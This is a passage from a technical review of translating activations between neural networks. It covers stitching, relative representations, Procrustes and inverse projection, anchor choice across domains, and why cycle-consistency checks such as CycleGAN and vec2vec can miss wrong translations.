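Smith and colleagues think these joins work because the activations form well-separated clusters, one per class. The map only has to move each cluster to a place that the receiver labels correctly, whatever information distinguishes the clusters. To test this, they widened the noise clusters. In one digit network, whose original accuracy was 98%, stitched accuracy fell from 99.7% at a radius of 0.5 to 96.0% at a radius of 1. The drop is consistent with their explanation, but it is small and was measured at one cut in each of two networks.

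In a cleaner demonstration, the researchers cut a single digit network, stitched it back to itself, and fitted the map to labels shifted by one, so that a picture of a 0 counted as a 1. Because both parts came from the same network, the correct translation is the map that changes nothing. At the later cuts, however, the fitted map learned the shifted labels about as accurately as the original network had learned the true ones. The map can evidently reassign clusters to other classes, so a translated "looks like a 0" score could be high for pictures of 9s.

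Bansal and colleagues found that untrained senders stitched badly, but Smith and colleagues got 100% at every cut when they fed colour patches through an untrained ResNet-18 into a digit network. The random layers preserved colour, which a linear classifier could read perfectly from every layer tested. The colour-patch result therefore doesn't depend on anything the sender learned. With greyscale digits, a linear classifier got about 98% on the untrained network's early activations and 83% on its last. So whether an untrained sender fails depends on the data as well as on the map.

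Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, give a theoretical account. Suppose the receiver's later layers make the best possible use of its activations, and the map can be any function. They prove that the stitched network then matches the receiver exactly when

$$I\big(h_R(x);\,y \mid h_S(x)\big)=0$$

The left side is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much information the receiver's activation adds about the label $y$ beyond what the sender's provides. In Correlated images, colour determines the label, so shape adds nothing and a sender that relies on colour must be able to pass the test. The same is true with the roles swapped, so testing both directions, as Almudévar and Ortega recommend, would not expose the difference either.

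They also prove that if two networks carry the same information about a label, they carry the same information about anything computed from that label. A label-fitted map can therefore be trusted only with concepts that follow from the label. "Is an even number" follows from the digit, so we can still read it from the stitched network's output. But the map can lose the slant of the handwriting without losing accuracy, because the digit doesn't determine the slant. Even for "is an even number", the result covers only inputs distributed like the fitting data, and it doesn't guarantee that a direction at the cut still gives the right score.

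Almudévar and Ortega tested the theory on 12,459 pairs of layers from 58 image classifiers, joining only networks of the same general type. Stitching nearly always worked when each layer's activations could be reconstructed almost perfectly from the other's, but it also often worked when the reconstruction was poor.

### Is it fair to use a task the receiver never learned?

A digit network has no correct answer for a red patch, so one can object that 100% accuracy in this case shows only that ten colours can be paired with ten outputs. On this view, no translation has failed, because no correct translation exists. Bansal and colleagues compared networks on a task that both could do, and nobody trying to translate concepts would fit a map between inputs as unrelated as photographs and birdsong.

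Smith and colleagues reply that they changed the task on purpose, because shape might leak through the sender as long as the images contain digits. I think the objection succeeds against part of their evidence. The colour-patch, noise and birdsong results show that accuracy can't reveal what information a map carries, but not that ordinary stitched pairs carry different information.

It doesn't affect the first colour experiment, where the images contain digits, the labels are correct and the receiver alone scores 97.8%. It also doesn't affect the join from ImageNet to Stylized, because both networks learned the same 1,000 classes. In that join, a sender biased towards texture works with a receiver trained to use shape. Both cases show that a difference in what two networks rely on can go unnoticed on a shared task. Neither proves that the sender lacks what the receiver uses, because leakage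 remains possible in both.

The objection does not apply to Balogh and Jelasity, because most of their evidence against task-loss matching comes from joining a network to itself, using its own images and the correct labels.

### Activations unlike any the receiver produces

Balogh and Jelasity trained ten ResNet-18s and ten small vision transformers (ViT-Ti) on CIFAR-10. They first tested whether stitching would identify each layer of a network as most similar to itself. They fitted a map from every layer to every other and took the pair with the highest stitched accuracy as the most similar. They then repeated the test between different networks, where the right answer is the layer at the same position. For direct matching, they also ranked layers by the remaining distance between activations instead of by accuracy.

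| Share of layers identified correctly | ResNet-18, same network | ViT-Ti, same network | ResNet-18, different networks | ViT-Ti, different networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task-loss matching | 63.75% | 24.17% | 35.28% | 10.00% |
| Direct matching, by accuracy | 100% | 100% | 66.39% | 11.85% |
| Direct matching, by distance | 100% | 100% | 92.50% | 25.19% |
| Guessing | 12.5% | 8.3% | 12.5% | 8.3% |

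The 100% scores for direct matching are less impressive than they look because, within one layer, the map that changes nothing already has zero error. But task-loss matching started from the direct match, and training then moved it away. Distant layers often reached the same accuracy as the layer itself, which is a problem for a measure of similarity and means that small differences may decide many of these comparisons.

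They suspected the same thing as Hernandez and colleagues, that the map was producing activations which the receiver never produces itself. To test this they trained a separate detector for each layer. A detector is a full-sized network that takes the receiver's activations at that layer as input. It first learns to classify them into the ten CIFAR-10 classes. A second round of training then adjusts its energy,

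$$E(a)=-\log\sum_{j} e^{z_j(a)}$$

where $a$ is the activation and $z_j$ is the detector's output for class $j$ before conversion to a probability. If all ten outputs are 0, the energy is about −2.3, and if one of them is 25 and the rest are 0, it is about −25. The second round pushes the energy down for activations that come from CIFAR-like images and up for activations that come from a large set of unrelated images.

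They then fed translated activations to the detectors and scored how well the energies of translated and genuine activations separated, from 0.5 (indistinguishable) to 1 (completely separate). With task-loss matching, most scores were close to 1, even where stitched accuracy was excellent. The main exceptions were early layers joined to themselves or to their counterparts. In some cases, training turned a perfect map from a layer to itself into one whose output the detector could flag as unusual. With direct matching, by contrast, activations looked normal whenever accuracy was high.

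This is much better evidence for the hacking hypothesis than the distances Hernandez and colleagues measured. But it covers only image classifiers, and Balogh and Jelasity say they don't know how far it generalises. The detectors also learned what counts as unusual from one collection of images, so a score near 0.5 doesn't prove that an activation is normal.

For a concept, the trouble is that its direction $w$ comes from the receiver's genuine activations. Take the red circles and blue squares again, with a sender that encodes only colour $c$. Let the receiver's activation have two entries, the shape $s$ and a spare entry $r$ that is always 0 on real pictures. Its later layers answer "circle" when

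$$s+3\max(0,\;r-1)>0$$

On real pictures the second term is always 0. A map that outputs $(-1,\,1+c)$ turns a red circle into $(-1, 2)$, which gives $-1+3=2$ and the answer "circle". It turns a blue square into $(-1, 0)$, which gives −1 and the answer "square". Every label is right, but the translated shape score is −1 for every picture, so the concept disagreement on every red circle is 2. Direct matching would have chosen $(c, 0)$, which is exact on the fitting data.

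*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) uses the term "hidden pathways" for units, directions or subcircuits that, like this one, are inactive on natural activations but influence behaviour when activations move outside their usual range. The paper studies researchers' manual edits to activations, but a label-fitted map can also push activations outside that range.

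### What direct matching leaves open

Direct matching avoids the worst of this, but the match can still get worse in later layers. Mai and colleagues fitted their maps directly, and on held-out images the distance at the cut was around 0.001. By the receiver's final layer the distance was much larger, especially after early cuts, presumably because the frozen layers amplify small errors. A concept that is nearly exact at the cut can therefore be badly off if we read it several layers later.

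Normal-looking activations aren't enough either. Smith and colleagues trained one autoencoder (a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it) on pictures of clothing and another on digits, then used a learned map to join the clothing encoder to the digit decoder. In one version, they paired translated clothing activations with digit activations so that the total distance between pairs was as small as possible, and trained the map to reduce that distance. The decoder turned clothes into clear, digit-like images. Because this training moves the translated activations closer to those of real digits, a detector of abnormal activations might well accept them, and the concept "has a closed loop" would get a plausible score for a handbag.

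## What happens to zero-shot translation when the kind of data changes?

Zero-shot translation tends to get worse when the anchors are a different kind of data from the test inputs. In the clearest test, product-review classifiers scored about 5 points lower on a 100-point scale when the anchors were Wikipedia sentences instead of reviews. Most published tests can't show such a loss because they take anchors and test inputs from the same collection.

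Researchers match up two networks' activation spaces using anchors, which are inputs that both networks process. In zero-shot stitching, they join a sender to another network's decoder (the part that turns activations into a label or a picture) without training a stitching layer on the task. The translation uses no labels, so it can't learn the task by itself, unlike the label-fitted maps in the colour and digit experiments.

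### Relative representations

Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues (2022), in *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication*, describe each input by its similarities to the anchors instead of by its raw activation. With anchors $a_1,\dots,a_k$, the relative representation of an input $x$ is

$$r(x)=\big(\cos(h(x),h(a_1)),\;\dots,\;\cos(h(x),h(a_k))\big),\qquad \cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

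Each network uses its own activations for both the input and the anchors. Rotating, reflecting or uniformly rescaling an activation space does not change the angles between activations. Two networks whose activations differ only in these ways therefore give every input the same relative representation, and a concept direction fitted on one network's cosines works on the other's. Adding a constant vector to all activations does change the angles, so Moschella and colleagues rely on the normalisation steps inside most networks to keep activations centred.

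Existing decoders take raw activations as input, so the method requires training a new decoder on relative representations before stitching.

### Procrustes translation

Maiorca, Moschella and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Space Translation via Semantic Alignment*, avoid this cost by mapping the sender's activations straight into the receiver's space. This is direct matching on the anchors, and their best results came from an affine map and from a map restricted to rotations and reflections. If the rows of $A$ and $B$ are the sender's and receiver's centred anchor activations, the restricted problem is

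$$\min_{Q^{\top}Q=I}\;\lVert AQ-B\rVert_F$$

Statisticians call this the orthogonal Procrustes problem, and it has an exact solution. The singular value decomposition writes $A^{\top}B$ as $USV^{\top}$, where $U$ and $V$ are orthogonal and $S$ is diagonal with no negative entries. The best map is then

$$Q=UV^{\top}$$

$Q$ doesn't change the length of any row of $A$, so minimising the distance is the same as maximising $\mathrm{tr}(Q^{\top}A^{\top}B)$, which equals $\mathrm{tr}(V^{\top}Q^{\top}U\,S)$. The matrix $V^{\top}Q^{\top}U$ is orthogonal, so none of its diagonal entries can exceed 1. The trace is therefore largest when this matrix is the identity, which happens when $Q=UV^{\top}$.

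If one network has shorter activations than the other, Maiorca and colleagues pad them with zeros. They also rescale each entry to variance 1, using the anchors to compute the scale. They tested the maps on pairs of separately trained encoders, with a classifier for each encoder and roughly as many anchors as there are entries in an activation. These are average accuracies:

| Dataset | Classifier with its own encoder | Relative representations | Affine map | Procrustes |
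|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, 100 classes | 0.76 | 0.30 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| MNIST | 0.96 | 0.50 | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| DBpedia (text) | 0.78 | 0.16 | 0.66 | 0.66 |

The image encoders were trained mostly on photographs, so MNIST's handwritten digits were unlike most of their training data. Translation still worked well with digits as the anchors. This suggests that a change in the kind of data does not hinder translation much if the anchors come from the new data too.

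### Inverse relative projection and latent functional maps

Procrustes translation requires both networks' anchor activations at the same time. Maiorca, Moschella and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Space Translation via Inverse Relative Projection*, remove this requirement by going through the relative representation and back out again:

$$\hat h_R(x)=r_S(x)\,\big(A_R^{\top}\big)^{\dagger}$$

Here $r_S(x)$ is the sender's relative representation, the rows of $A_R$ are the receiver's anchor activations scaled to length 1, and $\dagger$ is the pseudoinverse. The sender's owner can compute $r_S(x)$ and the receiver's owner can decode it without either having the other's network. The method still needs anchors that correspond between the networks, and it assumes that the two activation spaces differ by a rotation or reflection. It also assumes that the decoder ignores the length of an activation,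 because cosines discard length.

Anchors that point in nearly the same direction make the inverse unstable, so Maiorca and colleagues keep only anchors that are far from parallel. They make several such selections with different random starts and average the results. On a set of questions sorted by type, a stable inverse mattered more than a large number of anchors.

*Latent Functional Maps* (Fumero, Maiorca and colleagues, 2024) describes a method for translating functions of the inputs, instead of activations, between networks. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (Maiorca, 2026) explains the construction. Each network has a graph that links every activation to its $k$ nearest neighbours. The eigenvectors of the graph's Laplacian, a matrix that measures how much a function changes between neighbours, form a set of basic patterns that range from smooth to rapidly varying. A compact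 matrix $C$ converts a function's coefficients on one graph's patterns into coefficients on the other's. A concept score is a function of the inputs, so in principle $C$ can translate it.

This method assumes that inputs have similar neighbours in both networks, which is a weaker assumption than a rotation between them, but it needs enough inputs to make the neighbourhoods meaningful. Fumero and colleagues also use it to find corresponding inputs when few or no pairs are known. The graph contains only the inputs it was built from, so adding inputs from a new domain takes a further step. Describing a concept that picks out a few isolated inputs takes many rapidly varying patterns, so a compact $C$ will tend to blur it.

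### Anchors that miss a direction

Suppose activations have three entries, and the anchors are two daylight photographs with activations $(1,0,0)$ and $(0,1,0)$. The third entry records whether an animal is warmer or colder than its background, and is 0 for every daylight photograph. Two infrared images have activations $(1,1,1)$ and $(1,1,-1)$. The sender and receiver have identical activations, so the correct translation leaves them unchanged. We omit the centring and rescaling.

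Both $(1,1,1)$ and $(1,1,-1)$ have a cosine of $1/\sqrt{3}\approx 0.58$ with each anchor, so the two infrared images have the same relative representation, and no decoder can distinguish them.

| Method | $(1,1,1)$ becomes | $(1,1,-1)$ becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Relative representation | (0.58, 0.58) | (0.58, 0.58) |
| Inverse relative projection | (0.58, 0.58, 0) | (0.58, 0.58, 0) |
| Least squares, minimum norm | (1, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 0) |
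| Procrustes, first solution | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, −1) |
| Procrustes, second solution | (1, 1, −1) | (1, 1, 1) |

Procrustes has two solutions because $A^{\top}B$ has a singular value of 0, which leaves the sign of the third direction undetermined. Both solutions fit the anchors perfectly. For the concept "warm", whose direction is $(0,0,1)$, the first solution gives a concept disagreement of 0 on both images, the second gives 2, and least squares gives 1. A single infrared anchor at $(0,0,1)$ would fix all of these methods.

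Restricting the map to rotations and reflections helps. If the anchors miss only one direction, the restriction determines where that direction goes, up to its sign. If the vectors have 768 entries and the anchors cover 700 directions, 68 directions are missing. An unrestricted linear map could send each of these anywhere, which leaves $68\times768=52{,}224$ numbers undetermined. An orthogonal map has to send them to the 68 directions that the receiver's anchors miss, which leaves only $68\times67/2=2{,}278$ numbers undetermined, plus a choice of reflection.

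How much this helps depends on how well the assumption behind it holds. When Maiorca and colleagues translated between two autoencoders trained on MNIST from different random starts, the translated activations had an average cosine similarity of 0.94 with the receiver's own under an affine map and 0.90 under Procrustes. They concluded that such autoencoders differ by more than a rotation. For networks like these, Procrustes would use a wrong rule to fill in missing directions.

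Researchers can reduce the problem by spreading the anchors out. Moschella and colleagues encoded CIFAR-10 images with two vision transformers, then used relative representations to search one network's encodings for the match to each image encoded by the other. They scored the search by averaging 1 divided by the rank of the right image, so a perfect score is 1. Random anchors scored 0.27, and anchors chosen to lie as far apart as possible scored 0.37.

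They ran the same kind of search on about 20,000 English words, between two sets of word vectors, FastText and Word2Vec. From FastText to Word2Vec, random anchors scored 0.94. Anchors from the 1,000 most frequent words, after skipping the top 400, scored 0.84, and extending the range to the 10,000 most frequent raised the score to 0.93. In the other direction, the narrow range lowered the score only from 0.98 to 0.97. This is a mild shift, since frequent and less frequent words belong to the same language, and the average doesn't show how the rarest words fared.

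### Wikipedia anchors for product reviews

Moschella and colleagues ran the best test of a change of domain, using Amazon reviews in English, Spanish, French and Japanese. They encoded each language with a separate RoBERTa language model trained on that language. Using relative representations, they trained a classifier to tell good reviews from bad ones in one language, then gave it reviews in another language, encoded by that language's model.

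The anchors had to mean the same thing in all four languages. In one version they were English reviews with machine translations. In the other they were 768 sentences from Wikipedia, taken from a collection of sentences matched across languages. The test inputs were reviews in both versions, so only the second version changes the domain between anchors and test. The scores for the English classifier are weighted F1, which runs to 100 and takes both missed and false detections into account:

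| Language of the encoder and reviews | Classifier in the same language, review anchors | English classifier, review anchors | English classifier, Wikipedia anchors | English classifier, no translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 90.0 | 82.8 | 78.5 | 43.7 |
| French | 85.7 | 78.5 | 70.4 | 54.4 |
| Japanese | 81.0 | 65.7 | 66.3 | 48.7 |

Across the twelve pairs of different languages, the average fell from 75.2 with review anchors to 69.8 with Wikipedia anchors. Ten pairs got worse. The largest loss, from 76.5 to 63.9, was for French reviews in a Japanese classifier, and the largest gain was 1.6 points.

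Moschella and colleagues read this as evidence that the method is robust to the choice of anchors. That is a fair reading of the average result, since Wikipedia anchors keep most of the benefit over no translation. But a loss of 12 points in the worst cases is large for a task with only two answers.

The Wikipedia anchors still seem to capture the directions that carry sentiment. When the encoder and classifier were in the same language, the average score was 86.7 with review anchors and 86.8 with Wikipedia anchors, so cosines to Wikipedia sentences still separated good reviews from bad. The loss appeared only between languages, where two encoders have to produce similar cosines. Their cosines may match less closely when a review is compared with an encyclopedia sentence than when it is compared with another review. It is also possible that some Wikipedia pairs are poor translations, because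 they were matched automatically. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

### Is the map failing, or are the networks?

A stitched network can perform poorly on a new domain because the translation map is wrong there or because one of the networks never handled that domain well. Better anchors can fix only errors in the map.

Comparing the stitched score with each network's own score on the new domain helps to show whether a drop comes from the networks or from the translation between them. On Spanish reviews, the Spanish encoder scores 90.0 with a Spanish classifier, about the same as the English encoder on English reviews (90.1). The fall to 82.8 after stitching, and then to 78.5 with Wikipedia anchors, therefore comes from the translation. The Japanese encoder scores only 81.0 with its own classifier, so part of the gap between English and Japanese reviews exists before any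 translation. The rest, from 81.0 to 65.7, arises when the networks are stitched.

On the harder task of predicting ratings from one to five stars, the separate encoders averaged 55.9 within a language. Across languages, they averaged 42.5 with review anchors and 39.4 with Wikipedia anchors. Moschella and colleagues also trained classifiers on XLM-R, a single encoder for many languages, which needs no translation. These classifiers averaged 61.5 within a language and 58.2 across languages. Moving a classifier to another language therefore lowered the average by about 3 points when one network represented both languages, and by about 13 points when translating between two networks with review anchors.

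The same check applies to the anchors. Moschella and colleagues note that Wikipedia anchors can work for reviews only because the encoders learned from varied text and represent Wikipedia sentences properly. If a network can't represent an anchor, the cosine similarities to it are meaningless, even if the test inputs are easy.

Accuracy is not a useful measure of a translation when the receiver itself fails. The ImageNet network that Smith and colleagues tested failed on stylised images, so a perfect translation into it would reproduce its errors, and higher accuracy would mean that the translated activations differed from the receiver's own. Concept disagreement would still show whether the map is faithful, but not whether the receiver's score is right.

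### New data that the anchors already cover

Several experiments that look like tests on new domains also use anchors from the new domain. Moschella and colleagues stitched ImageNet encoders on CIFAR-100 and described the anchors as out-of-domain, but they meant outside the encoder's training data, not different from the test inputs. Averaged over twelve pairs of encoders, stitching lowered F1 from 87.9 to 74.5 when the labels were 20 broad classes, and from 81.7 to 60.7 when they were 100 narrow ones. The pictures were the same, so the broad labels hid some of the translation's errors.

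Maiorca and colleagues tested translation between text and pictures on N24News, a set of news articles with pictures. Each encoder received either the text or the picture. With 2,000 anchors, each an article's text paired with its picture, Procrustes translation let a classifier trained on pictures work on text. The classifier did better on translated text than on pictures. This is an impressive way to reuse a classifier, but the anchors already include text and pictures from the same news collection, so the test doesn't measure how well translation works on other kinds of article.

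The gain also shows that the translated activations did not match the receiver's own activations for the same articles. The text evidently supplied information about the news category that the pictures lacked. This mismatch can be a problem when translating a concept, because one such as "taken outdoors" would still get a score from the translated text even if the article never mentions where the photograph was taken.

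Maiorca and colleagues also stitched encoders and classifiers across ordinary and greyscale CIFAR-10 images. This is a real change of style, but they show the results only in a plot and don't discuss how much accuracy fell.

Maiorca and colleagues tested inverse relative projection by translating activations for Wikipedia sentences between language models, again with matched sentences as anchors. The translated activations had an average cosine of 0.97 with the English model's own for Spanish, French and Japanese. Two different English sentences have an average cosine of 0.93 in that model, with a standard deviation of 0.05, so 0.97 is within the normal range for unrelated sentences. Accuracy is more informative. It was 0.62 on CIFAR-100, compared with 0.82 without stitching, and 0.55 on N24News text, compared with 0.70.

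Newer work mostly improves the method and keeps this kind of test. *Connecting Neural Models Latent Geometries with Relative Geodesic Representations* (2025) replaces cosines with distances measured along the curved surface on which the activations lie. It tests this on five image datasets, including birds and house numbers, by applying one encoder's decoder to another encoder's representations. *Improving Relative Representations with Learned Anchors and Whitened Inner Products* (2026) learns each anchor as a weighted mixture of samples, then evaluates the result on an encoder that took no part in the learning, which is a strict test of whether the anchors work for a new network. Neither paper tests whether anchors from one kind of data work for another. Of all the experiments described here, only the one with Wikipedia anchors tests this against a same-domain baseline.

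### Does similarity on one dataset predict similarity on another?

A good translation on photographs would be a reason to expect a good one on other data if networks that are similar on one dataset were similar on all of them. Ciernik and colleagues (2024), in *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, tested whether similarity carries over in this way, using 64 vision models and 23 datasets. They computed linear CKA for every pair of models on each dataset and checked whether the pairs that scored high on one dataset also scored high on another. They did not fit any maps between the models.

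CKA is directly relevant to Procrustes translation because a linear CKA of 1 means that the two networks' centred activations, on the inputs used to compute it, differ only by a rotation or reflection and a uniform scaling.

Across all pairs of datasets, the average correlation was 0.756, with a standard deviation of 0.124. The ranking of model pairs therefore carries over fairly well, but over 40% of the variation remains unexplained. The correlation also doesn't measure the level of similarity. If every pair's CKA halved on a new dataset, the correlation would be 1, although the rotations would fit much worse. Ciernik and colleagues found that the CKA values varied between datasets, most of all for moderately similar pairs.

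How the models were trained mattered more than their architecture or size. Models that learned from images without labels gave the most consistent similarities. Similarities between models trained to classify images and models trained on images with captions were the least consistent. Ciernik and colleagues suggest that both types overfit to the categories they learned, so their features transfer poorly to images without those categories. Another explanation they offer is that they took the label-free models' activations from a point further from the models' final task.

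Similarities between networks were consistent across datasets of everyday objects and scenes, but those measured on aircraft photographs, eye scans and tissue slides were inconsistent with those on almost every other dataset. A high CKA on everyday photographs is therefore not reliable evidence that a map fitted on them will work on tissue slides. Recomputing CKA on the slides requires no labels or map, and a low value would show that no rotation can match the two networks well on them.

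## Does a round trip through two translations show that they are right?

A round trip doesn't show that the translations are right, because if the first map translates an activation wrongly, the second can undo the mistake and return the activation exactly to its starting point. Round trips still appeal to testers because they don't need matched pairs of activations. Measuring concept disagreement requires running the same input through both networks, which isn't always possible.

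Write $T_{SR}$ for the map from the sender's activation space to the receiver's, and $T_{RS}$ for the map back. The cycle error of an input $x$ is

$$C(x)=\big\lVert T_{RS}\big(T_{SR}(h_S(x))\big)-h_S(x)\big\rVert$$

With a third network $Q$, the trip can go from $S$ to $R$ to $Q$ and back to $S$:

$$\big\lVert T_{QS}\big(T_{RQ}(T_{SR}(h_S(x)))\big)-h_S(x)\big\rVert$$

Neither formula contains $h_R(x)$, the receiver's own activation, so neither can measure how far a translation is from it.

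### CycleGAN

The idea became popular through CycleGAN, a method for translating images. In *Unpaired Image-to-Image Translation using Cycle-Consistent Adversarial Networks*, Zhu, Park and colleagues (2017) wanted to turn horses into zebras, or aerial photographs into maps, using two collections of pictures without matched pairs. They used adversarial training, in which one network learns to tell translated pictures from real ones while the translator learns to make pictures that the first network classifies as real.

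Zhu and colleagues point out that this leaves too much freedom, because a large enough network could pair the inputs with the target pictures in any order and its outputs as a group would still look right. To limit this, they trained a map back at the same time and penalised the cycle error in both directions, so that a round trip would return the original input, as translating a sentence from English to French and back should return the original sentence. The penalty rules out maps that merge different inputs, but it can't rule out a wrong pairing, because every one-to-one pairing can be reversed.

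One experiment tested the parts of the method on street photographs, which the translator had to turn into label maps marking each pixel as road, car, tree and so on. The translator labelled 10% of pixels correctly when trained on cycle error alone, 53% with adversarial training alone, and 58% with both. A similar system trained on matched pairs labelled 85% correctly.

### Two swaps that cancel

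Suppose the sender and receiver have identical activations with two entries, "striped" and "furry", so the correct translation changes nothing. Suppose also that both fitted maps swap the two entries. A photograph's activation of $(3,1)$ becomes $(1,3)$ in the receiver's space and $(3,1)$ again when mapped back. The cycle error is 0 for this and every other input, but the concept disagreement here is 2 for both concepts. If swapping the entries leaves the overall distribution of activations unchanged, adversarial training won't reveal the error either.

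Zhu and colleagues saw this happen when their translator sometimes swapped the labels for "tree" and "building". They suggest that fixing this may require some labelled data. The translator also often turned Monet's daytime paintings into photographs of sunsets, which can satisfy the adversarial and cycle terms just as well as daytime photographs would.

Moriakov, Adler and Teuwen (2020), in *Kernel of CycleGAN as a Principle homogeneous space*, prove the general result. Start with two maps whose outputs have exactly the right distributions and whose cycle error is zero. Let $\varphi$ be any invertible rearrangement of the sender's activations that leaves their distribution unchanged. Applying $\varphi$ before the outward map and undoing it after the return map gives another perfect score:

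$$\varphi^{-1}\big(T_{RS}(T_{SR}(\varphi(h)))\big)=\varphi^{-1}(\varphi(h))=h$$

They also prove the converse, that any two perfect solutions differ by exactly one such rearrangement. If the activations follow a spherical Gaussian distribution, every rotation is such a rearrangement, so there are infinitely many perfect solutions. Real activations are less symmetrical, which may leave fewer simple rearrangements for training to find. But the problem also occurs in practice. When Moriakov and colleagues trained a CycleGAN to translate a collection into itself, it could learn a rearrangement instead of leaving the inputs unchanged. *AlignFlow* (2019) gives a similar proof for permutations of coordinates, using maps that are invertible by design.

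A third network helps in some cases. If the map from $S$ to $R$ swaps "striped" and "furry" but the maps from $R$ to $Q$ and from $Q$ to $S$ are correct, then $(3,1)$ comes back as $(1,3)$, with a cycle error of about 2.8. But if every map into or out of $R$ makes the swap, the two swaps cancel and $(3,1)$ comes back unchanged. Adding more networks doesn't help then, since any loop that enters $R$ must also leave it.

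### Round trips on a new domain

If the outward map multiplies by a matrix $M$ and the return map by $M^{-1}$, then $M^{-1}Mh=h$ for every vector $h$. The cycle error therefore stays at zero under any change of domain, whether $h$ comes from a daylight photograph, an infrared image or a random number generator.

The fitting data again contains only red circles and blue squares, and both networks encode shape and colour as $(s,c)$. The two entries are always equal in this data, so a map that swaps them fits perfectly. A red square has activation $(-1,1)$, which the swap turns into $(1,-1)$, a blue circle. The return map swaps the entries back to $(-1,1)$, so the round trip has no error even though both concepts were off by 2 after the first translation.

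A round trip cannot show whether a Procrustes map between activations of the same dimension is right. If the solution is unique, fitting in the opposite direction gives the transpose of the original matrix, and the transpose of a rotation is its inverse. The round trip therefore recovers the original activations exactly, even when the translation is wrong.

### Lost directions

A round trip can show that information has been lost. If the sender's activations have $d_S$ entries and the receiver's have only $d_R$, linear maps have to drop at least $d_S-d_R$ directions on the way. The mean squared cycle error then has a minimum:

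$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[C(x)^2\big]\;\ge\;\sum_{i=d_R+1}^{d_S}\lambda_i$$

Here $\lambda_1\ge\lambda_2\ge\dots$ are the eigenvalues of the second-moment matrix $\Sigma$ of the sender's activations. A round trip from 768 entries to 512 and back loses at least 256 directions. A round trip that starts in the smaller space can be exact, so a tester should measure the error starting from each space.

The maps that reach this minimum drop the directions in which the fitting data are thinnest. When new inputs use those directions, the cycle error grows, so a round trip does detect a change of domain in this case. In the infrared example, the minimum-norm least-squares map turned $(1,1,1)$ into $(1,1,0)$ because no anchor used the third entry. Mapping back gives $(1,1,0)$ again, and the tester can detect the problem from the cycle error of 1. A Procrustes map followed by its inverse returns $(1,1,1)$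 exactly, so the cycle error is 0 even if the map turned "warm" into "cold".

Nonlinear translators can hide such a loss. Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, trained a CycleGAN on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 maps. Many photographs fit the same map, so it should be impossible to recover the exact original. But translating the map back restored details such as black dots on a white roof, even though that part of the map looked plain grey. The translator had stored them in faint, fine-grained variations of brightness. Adding noise to the map with a standard deviation of about 3 brightness levels out of 256 changed the reconstruction almost as much as stronger noise did, and saving the map as a JPEG destroyed it.

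The same check should work on activations, by adding slight noise to the translated activation before translating it back. If the cycle error rises sharply, the maps are probably storing information in variations too small to affect a concept score much.

### Useful maps that don't return

Good translations can still have a large cycle error. Suppose each network's activation is a single number, $u$ for the sender and $v$ for the receiver, both with mean 0 and variance 1, and with a correlation of 0.8. The best linear prediction of $v$ from $u$ is $0.8u$, and the best linear prediction of $u$ from $v$ is $0.8v$. Each prediction shrinks towards the mean because part of the number it predicts is unpredictable. A round trip therefore returns $0.64u$ instead of $u$, even though both translations are the best linear ones.

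| Multiplier from $S$ to $R$ | Multiplier from $R$ to $S$ | $u$ returns as | Mean squared error, $S$ to $R$ | Mean squared error, $R$ to $S$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.8 | $0.64u$ | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| 0.8 | 1.25 | $u$ | 0.36 | 0.56 |
| 1 | 1 | $u$ | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| −1 | −1 | $u$ | 3.60 | 3.60 |

Of the pairs of maps compared here, only the two best maps have a cycle error. Replacing the return map with the exact inverse of the outward map removes that error but makes the return translation worse. Reversing the sign in both directions also gives a perfect round trip, but the average translation error is ten times that of the best maps.

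For activations with more than one dimension, the round trip through two least-squares maps scales the activation along each of a set of directions by a squared canonical correlation, which measures how well the two networks predict each other along that direction. If separately fitted regressions return nearly every activation almost unchanged, both must be accurate on the fitting data. A low cycle error is therefore much better evidence of accuracy when the maps were fitted separately to matched activations than when they were trained to undo each other.

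### vec2vec

In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a cycle term to translate between text encoders, which are networks that turn a whole text into one vector, called its embedding. Their method, vec2vec, needs a large set of embeddings from each encoder, but the two sets can come from entirely different texts.

Each encoder has an input adapter, a small network that converts its embeddings into a shared space. A shared backbone network processes the result, and an output adapter converts it into the embedding space of the chosen encoder. With $B$ for the backbone, the translation from sender to receiver is

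$$T_{SR}=\mathrm{out}_R\circ B\circ\mathrm{in}_S$$

Jha and colleagues train all the parts together, using four terms:

- The adversarial term makes translated embeddings hard to distinguish from the receiver's own. It does the same for the two encoders' vectors in the shared space.
- The reconstruction term requires an embedding that goes through the shared space and back out to its own encoder to return unchanged.
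- The cycle term penalises the squared cycle error in both directions.
- The distance-preserving term keeps the inner products between pairs of translated embeddings consistent with the target space. For vectors of fixed length, this also fixes their distances.

A pair of maps can swap two concepts and still make all four terms zero if the swap leaves the distribution of embeddings unchanged, because a swap also preserves distances. The method therefore depends on real embeddings being asymmetric enough to rule out such swaps. Jha and colleagues expect different encoders to share a geometry that makes this possible. They checked the translations by comparing each one with the receiver's own embedding of the same text.

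They trained translators for every pairing of five encoders, called Granite, GTR, GTE, Stella and E5. The training texts came from Natural Questions, a collection of search queries with answers from Wikipedia. The main measure was how often the receiver's own embedding of the right text was the nearest to the translation among all the candidates. These are averages over the 20 directions of translation:

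| Test texts | Number of candidates | Right text is nearest | Cosine with the receiver's own embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 8,192 | 96% | 0.83 |
| Tweets | 800 | 94% | 0.80 |
| Medical records | 8,192 | 35% | 0.79 |

The results on tweets support Jha and colleagues' conclusion that the translator is robust even to texts very unlike its training data, although finding the right tweet is easier because there are only 800 candidates. The results on medical records mostly don't support it. For translations from Granite to GTE, accuracy fell from 95% on Natural Questions to 8% on medical records, while the cosine fell only from 0.87 to 0.85. Random guessing would score about 0.01%, so some information survives, but much less than the cosine suggests. On the same records, a baseline that outputs weighted averages of the candidates reached a cosine of 0.92 while ranking the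 right record little better than chance.

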